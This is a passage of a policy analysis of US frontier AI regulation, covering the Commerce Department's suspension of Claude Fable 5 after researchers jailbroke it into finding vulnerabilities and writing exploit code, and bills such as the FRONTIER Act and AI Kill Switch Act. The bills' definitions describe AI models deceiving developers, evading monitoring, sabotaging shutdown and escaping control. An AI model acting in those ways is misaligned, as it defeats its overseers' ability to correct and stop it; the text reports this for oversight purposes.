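The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave Biden a way to make developers report without waiting for Congress. The Act lets a president put military orders ahead of civilian ones, and section 705 lets the government collect information it needs to carry out the Act. The Commerce Department has long used this power to survey industries that supply the military. A person who willfully refuses to answer can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

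In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Companies training models above 10^26 operations, or acquiring very large computing clusters, would have to report every quarter on what they were doing and what they planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, including any about safety tests and the security of model weights. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office, and Trump revoked the order it was based on.

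Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act authorizes this reporting requirement. Supporters argued that the military already relies on AI, so officials need to know what the industry can build and how secure it is. Opponents replied that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defense, and that a permanent reporting system for a largely civilian technology looks more like regulation than a survey. They could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance. No court settled the question before Trump ended the requirement.

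A later president could try section 705 again without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, most of which is temporary. The section gives the government power to collect information, so it could support reporting, the third step on the scale of obligations. But it is a poor basis for making a company submit a model for testing or wait for permission to release it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

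On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

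The department's directive required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

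Anthropic wrote that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company gave a fuller explanation on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government acted after learning of the researchers' report.

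The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting Fable back on sale. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

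The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Fortune (2026) reported, and on June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Public access to Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set out no criteria for doing so and no way to appeal.

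CAISI had expertise in this kind of problem, but little influence over the decision to block the models. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. Transformer described the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

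BIS used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this case the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

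It is far from clear that the law allows this. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, because BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers.

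In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal basis more plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, such as those that help someone develop hacking tools the rules already cover. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether existing law covered it. A legal technology company challenged the directive in court on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

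The suspension did not technically violate the June order, because the order's clause against licensing does not limit agencies' other powers. But the order's framework is supposed to rest on voluntary cooperation, and for 18 days a company needed permission to offer a model it had already released. Spencer Fane concluded that such directives make the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". The firm also noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. A company can lawfully refuse such a request, but it would be less inclined to after seeing the government force a competitor's best models offline.

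### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's conflict with Anthropic had begun months earlier over a different matter. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

On February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. As the law blog Notice & Comment observed, the Pentagon invoked a rarely used supply-chain security law, although it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

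The Pentagon made two designations under two different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation on March 26, and the government appealed (the date comes from Anthropic (2026), the company's brief in the other case). The Justice Department had defended a much narrower version of the ban in the California court. Its lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

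The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was less sympathetic and in April refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They heard arguments in May.

The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on August 27 and set aside the designation before her. The government had by then submitted the evidence it had relied on, and she wrote that "the record is slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal, and the D.C. Circuit case was still open. Thayer defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America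 First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

This dispute is strong evidence that an administration opposed to AI regulation will coerce an AI company, but poor evidence that it wants safer models, because the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model. The dispute also makes the Fable suspension harder to interpret. Officials may have been sincerely worried about the jailbreak, but they might well have treated another company more gently. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof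 that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon.

### Action against state laws

Agencies followed the written policy more closely in opposing state regulation. Trump's December 2025 order told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state is regulating business beyond its borders or that its law conflicts with federal law. The second argument is hard to use against a state law on frontier safety because Congress has not passed a federal law on the subject.

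In February 2026 the White House also tried to stop a state bill before it passed, sending a letter opposing Utah's HB 286. The bill, sponsored by a Republican legislator, would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. These requirements are on the second step of the scale, among the lightest a law can impose. The letter had no legal force, but a Republican legislature had political reasons to take it seriously. The letter was also in tension with Trump's December order, which said federal legislation should leave child safety to the states.

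Trump had told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The FTC published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026. The main objection is that the FTC cannot override state law this way. A policy statement tells companies how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it, but does not bind courts or states. Even if judges accepted the FTC's reasoning about altered answers, it would not obviously invalidate a state law that requires a company to publish a safety plan.

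On September 30, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC had also opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions, and can sue them for misleading the public. It could therefore use existing law against a developer that exaggerated its safety testing. The FTC would find it much harder to use the same law to require a developer to test its models.

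## Bills that require disclosure, audits and emergency powers: the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department the general authority over frontier developers that federal agencies now lack. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Developers would have to publish safety plans (2 on the scale of obligations), report incidents (3) and undergo audits (4), and the Secretary of Commerce could order them to stop developing or using a dangerous model (7). The bill doesn't require government testing (5) or licensing (6), so a company could still release a model without prior approval.

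LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors, and in early September it showed the bill pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill is good evidence of what two well-informed members of opposite parties could agree on, but with only six sponsors in a chamber of 435, it is weak evidence of what the House would pass.

### Which models and companies the bill covers

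The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) and other substantial changes. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, so the bill covers some models that their method would miss.

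A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
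- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. It also excludes damage that builds up slowly, such as thousands of separate small frauds, because the harm must come from one incident.

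A critical safety incident, which triggers a duty to report, is any of four events: someone without authorization accesses, alters or steals a model's weights; a catastrophic risk turns into harm; the developer loses control of a model; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four triggers require no harm, so officials would hear about some near misses. The bill does not define loss of control, and companies and officials may disagree about what it includes.

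The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development. Both figures include affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months. A company must meet the thresholds for both to enter a higher tier, and it keeps all the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
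| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, internal-use risk reports and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization |

The two tests keep small companies out of the costlier tiers, but they would also keep a research company that had spent $20 billion on AI and earned less than $50 million in the lowest tier, however capable its models were.

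### What developers would have to publish and report

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Much of it would be basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The report would also have to include any catastrophic risk assessment the developer carried out under its safety framework. But only large developers would need a framework, so a smaller one could apparently comply without reporting any risk results.

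A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The 72 hours would start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, a company would explain which levels of capability it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The company would also describe how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. Companies would choose their own risk thresholds, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

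Each year, a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The developer would publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule, the developer would also send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from frontier models it uses internally. This summary could reveal risks from a model the developer has not yet released.

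Under the registration rule, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing system, the bill gives officials no power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day. Breaking the other disclosure and audit duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The US Attorney General could sue for these penalties, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports.

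### How independent verification would work

The annual audit, like the one under the White House Accord, would not show whether a company's own rules are strict enough. For the very large tier, the bill adds a second check by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that judges whether the company's framework, management and safeguards adequately control catastrophic risk.

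To get a license, an assessor would have to give the Under Secretary a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend fixes and check that companies made them, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the assessor was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's license if its plan proved misleading, if the assessor seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence or failed in its duties under the Act, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. An assessor could also lose its license because models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This defense would give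 assessors a good reason to document the problems they find.

An assessor would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over the final report before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the recommendations, and the assessor would have another seven to say whether it thought that was enough. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the assessor would have to file an extra report within seven days.

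The bill would require the Under Secretary to write rules on when a company must take corrective action. A company could ignore recommendations those rules did not cover, but it would still have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, so customers and investors could see much of the criticism.

If the assessor concluded that a model's safeguards were inadequate and that this posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary would then consider an emergency order but would not have to issue one.

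There may be too few qualified assessors to make this system work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, pointed out that certified assessors and many of the evaluation methods they would need did not yet exist. That is also a problem for the FRONTIER Act. Very large developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the government licensed the first one with room for clients, so the duty would never start if nobody qualified. The licensing rules could take 180 days, so even if the first license came immediately afterward, a company might have no assessor until about 18 months after the bill became law.

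To attract assessors to the market, the bill protects them, but not developers, from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed. Assessors could still be sued for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection makes the work less risky for a new firm, but it also removes one reason to be careful.

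### The emergency order, step by step

The strongest power in the bill belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could stop all work on the model or only certain uses or users. The procedure has several stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, after consulting the Under Secretary. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem or object, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too urgent.
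2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, and lasts 90 days.
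5. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts each time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.
6. The Secretary must lift an order when the developer meets the conditions stated in it, or when the imminent risk has passed.

Developers could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, unless they claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. They could then sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would have to hear the case quickly and could overturn the order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would remain in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

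The maximum penalty for defying an order is $10 million per violation per day. A company that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days would owe up to $450 million for a single continuing violation. That is 9% of $5 billion, the three-year revenue a company must exceed to enter the very large tier. Ignoring a final order for its full 90 days could add $900 million. A person who willfully violated an order could also face up to 10 years in prison.

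The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm, and an imminent one as "present or impending." The Secretary could therefore argue that a model poses an imminent risk as soon as that chance exists, even if no disaster is close. A judge might interpret "imminent" more strictly, but the developer would have to comply with the provisional order first.

The emergency section would also restrict the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes it as the only means by which any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill's text, this limit also covers the president, and a developer can sue over an order issued any other way. For a suspension like that of Claude Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department would have to give its reasons and eventually hold a hearing. But the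 limit applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. Officials could perhaps avoid it by citing a lesser danger, such as a jailbreak that might help hackers without threatening 50 people or $1 billion of property.

### Thresholds, benefits and efficiency

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. This protects smaller companies from a regulator that wants to expand its authority, and it lets the government stop regulating models that are no longer dangerous as the technology spreads. Epoch AI forecasts rapid growth in the number of such models, so officials may need to raise the thresholds.

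The bill tells the Under Secretary to take gains in algorithmic efficiency into account, and those gains are a reason to lower the threshold. If a developer matched a 10^26-operation model with a tenth of the computing, the new model would need only 10^25 operations, so it would fall outside the disclosure rules and, normally, the emergency power. Congress would still have to pass a new law to cover it.

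The bill reduces this problem by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not count the computing a model uses to answer questions. The leading companies will probably stay above the threshold anyway, because they can use efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of cheaper ones. The bill is more likely to miss companies that match last year's leading models at much lower cost. It does cover one such case, because an emergency order also applies to later models trained largely on a suspended model's outputs.

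The assessors' benchmark is also contested. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both, but it sets no upper limit on that risk. For example, a hypothetical model might offer $100 billion in benefits and carry a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. If an assessor multiplied likelihood by size, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass, even if an inexpensive safeguard could halve the danger. The bill also gives no method for comparing money with lives, and the company selling the model would probably supply much of the evidence about its benefits.

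A fixed limit would require officials to choose an acceptable probability of mass death, and assessors to measure such small probabilities with methods that barely exist. It could also block models that are useful as well as dangerous, such as Claude Mythos. A better test might combine the two approaches by weighing benefits against risks and also requiring any safeguard whose burden is small compared with the danger it removes.

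The emergency power uses a different standard from the assessment. The Secretary could stop a model without weighing its benefits, so a model that passed its assessment could still receive an order.

### Objections from both directions

Most of the organized criticism came from people who wanted stronger rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the June draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, viewed the July bill more favorably but still wanted changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent auditing, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. It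 also asked for clearer auditing provisions and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

Section 9, which blocks new state duties on the same subjects, would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish a framework and longer to hire an assessor. Delaying section 9 would solve this timing problem without weakening anything else in the bill.

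Safety advocates could also object that assessors examine the company on a schedule and don't have to clear a model before release, so a dangerous model might reach the public between two reports. The bill's defenders can reply that assessors have access to the company throughout the year, must warn the government quickly about an imminent danger, and can examine risks from models the company uses only internally. A check at release would do little about those risks. But assessors cannot delay a release themselves, so they have to persuade the Secretary to act, and the Secretary may refuse.

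People who oppose regulation altogether make different arguments, such as Trump's about competition with China, which applies to this bill as much as to any other. The sponsors tried to answer it by keeping the heaviest duties for the biggest companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that not every developer should face the same regulation. Trahan argued that the bill would give companies a single national standard and protect the public without slowing innovation, according to the press release in Capitol Releases. The audits and reports would still take money and staff time. Since a company could publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, the bill seems unlikely to delay many models unless the Secretary issues an order.

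The risk of political abuse, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made plain, is harder to address. A hostile Secretary could use a provisional order to take a company's best model off the market for weeks before the company could get ordinary court review. The hearing offers only partial protection, because the Secretary makes the decision and may choose the hearing officer. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, which might discourage the worst abuses. Letting a judge review provisional orders would protect companies better, but it could let a dangerous model back into use during the litigation.

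### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much broader proposal that also covers worker training, AI fraud, cybersecurity and research. Obernolte and Trahan released it on June 4 as a discussion draft, to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill keeps only the part on frontier models and changes much of it.

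| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Lowest tier | Revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Anyone who trains a frontier model |
| Licensed assessor required | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
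| Assessor's warning of imminent risk | To the Attorney General within 7 days | To the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Provisional, final and renewable orders |
| Expiry | After 3 years | None |

Several of the changes make the bill tougher. The emergency order is new, and the duties no longer expire. Under the July version, an assessor that found an imminent danger would alert an official with the power to stop the model, rather than prosecutors who could seek penalties and an injunction, as in the June version. The sponsors also expanded the definition of catastrophic risk to include help with cyber weapons.

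Other changes favor companies. A developer with $1 billion in revenue the previous year would have needed a licensed assessor under the June draft, but would probably need only an annual compliance audit under the July bill. The June definition of a critical safety incident included any failure of a model's safeguards, which could have covered an ordinary jailbreak. The July bill replaced that with actual harm and certain kinds of deception. It also added a requirement that catastrophic harm come from a single incident.

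The sponsors also dropped some useful support. The draft would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for it for three years, far more than the center's 2026 budget. The July bill authorizes no funding for the Under Secretary's office, apart from fees to cover registration costs. It also leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, whistleblowers could have won reinstatement and double back pay if their employer retaliated against them. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill.

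Even the June draft was a large step for a Republican sponsor in a year when the White House opposed compulsory rules, though many of its ideas were not new. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, found that the draft's scope was very similar to that of frontier laws in three states and that it greatly expanded the independent audits Illinois lawmakers had approved. Obernolte's support shows that a Republican could accept such duties at the federal level, especially as part of a deal that limited what states could do.

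### Trahan's November rewrite

After Democrats won control of both houses on November 3, Trahan began revising the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents. Companies would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human help, and let auditors examine it.

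The July bill does not mention recursive self-improvement. Under it, assessors would examine catastrophic risks from internal use and large developers would report on them, but a company might automate most of its research without identifying any risk that met the bill's definition. The government could learn of that automation earlier under the new requirements. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track recursive self-improvement and let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on it, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Trahan's version would go further by including it in compulsory disclosures and audits. But the Institute for Security and Technology listed measures of recursive self-improvement among the tools that did not yet exist, so an auditor might struggle to determine how much of a company's research its AI was doing.

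Trahan described her changes in a section-by-section document dated November 19 but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). When Lau and colleagues published their account on December 1, Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Neither account reports that he had publicly ruled out supporting them.

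The election gave Trahan a reason to move closer to her party. In June, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) had predicted that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead of her deal with Obernolte. A tougher bill would have a better chance of becoming that framework. She would still need some Republican votes for cloture in the Senate and Trump's signature, and having Obernolte's name on the bill would help her get both. If the House does not pass the bill by January 3, she will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, with or without Obernolte.

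## Bills that require pre-release testing, shutdown powers or a halt

The FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model without showing it to the government first, but several other bills would not. Between December 2024 and November 2026, members of Congress proposed making government testing compulsory (5 on the scale of obligations), letting officials block a release or order a shutdown, and banning the most capable systems.

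### The Senate's 2024 bill

In April 2024, four senators published a framework for federal oversight of extreme AI risks, meaning biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. The senators were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine. Romney introduced it as a bill on December 19, with the other three and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as cosponsors.

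The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It applied to models above 10^26 training operations that were available to American users, if they were general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or hacking. A release would have worked like this:

1. The office designs a standard test. The test measures how far a model raises danger above a "baseline risk", which is what a person could do toward such an attack without a frontier model.
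2. The developer runs the test on its own model and sends the office the results, with written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The Under Secretary in charge of the office may open a review, which must end within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. If the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks, the Under Secretary may prohibit the release, and must explain why.
5. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each may take another 90 days.

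A developer that used every stage could have waited about nine months. Violations would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have faced up to 10 years in prison. The Under Secretary would have had a veto, which is slightly weaker than a licensing power because a model could be released if the Under Secretary chose not to review it. No clause expressly required developers to withhold a model during a review, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

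The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired, and he is unlikely to have expected it to pass. Still, it shows that two Republican senators were willing to let a federal official block a model on safety grounds before Trump returned to office. The testing bills of the next two years were no stricter on that point.

### Testing at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had outlined a licensing system in 2023, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill would require the Energy Department to start a program within 90 days of enactment to evaluate every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department runs the national nuclear laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the models covered,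 but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model, including an open-source one, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in Romney's bill.

The bill would bar a company from releasing a model if the company refused to participate, but not if the model did badly. A developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report from the department and release the model the next day. That is weaker than the "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But the senators set no deadline for testing and did not define participation. If the department took a year to test a model, the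 developer could not be sure that releasing it in the meantime was legal.

The senators also wanted tests for more kinds of harm than Romney had. Their list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which they define as a system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Testers can look for deception in a laboratory, but they would struggle to test one model for its effect on the labor market, because that depends on how thousands of employers use it.

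The program is largely meant to prepare for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system that covers licensing requirements and the monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to develop options for controlling it, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

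Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post by a specialist in industrial security rules, called this a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to turn into active regulation. "Regulatory scheme" is fair, since a company that must hand over its weights or pay $1 million a day is being regulated. But "certain" is too strong, because a licensing system would need another act of Congress and this bill has an expiry date.

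### Review by the National Security Agency

On November 10, 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House. The bill would make the NSA's role and the 30-day period in Trump's June order compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to supply information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

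The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer could then generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which would give the agency more control over a release than the Energy Department would have under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

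The deadline in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill puts the public at risk when officials are slow, because an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the date. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a delay could instead hurt the company, whose model might sit unreleased. The deadline makes Gottheimer and Lawler's bill much easier for industry to accept, but it also makes the bill's value depend on how many qualified people the NSA can assign to the job.

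### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require the largest companies to keep the technical means to turn off their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would not require testing before release.

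The bill would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at prevailing American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would have to update both definitions every year. Unlike the official who would run the FRONTIER Act, the department could lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

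A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off some or all users, and shut it down completely. It would have 15 days to report a covered incident, against 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Any of these counts as an incident if it happens outside structured testing:

- The system, or someone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
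- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines broadly as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that an incident had occurred, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency order is for present or impending danger. In practice the two may differ little, since three of the four kinds of incident require no injury or damage. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. A minor fault might justify slowing the system down or blocking certain accounts.

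The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its being issued. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to wait for a final version of the order first. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's orders, these would have no expiry date. The penalty for defying one would be up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum, and for other violations up to $2 million.

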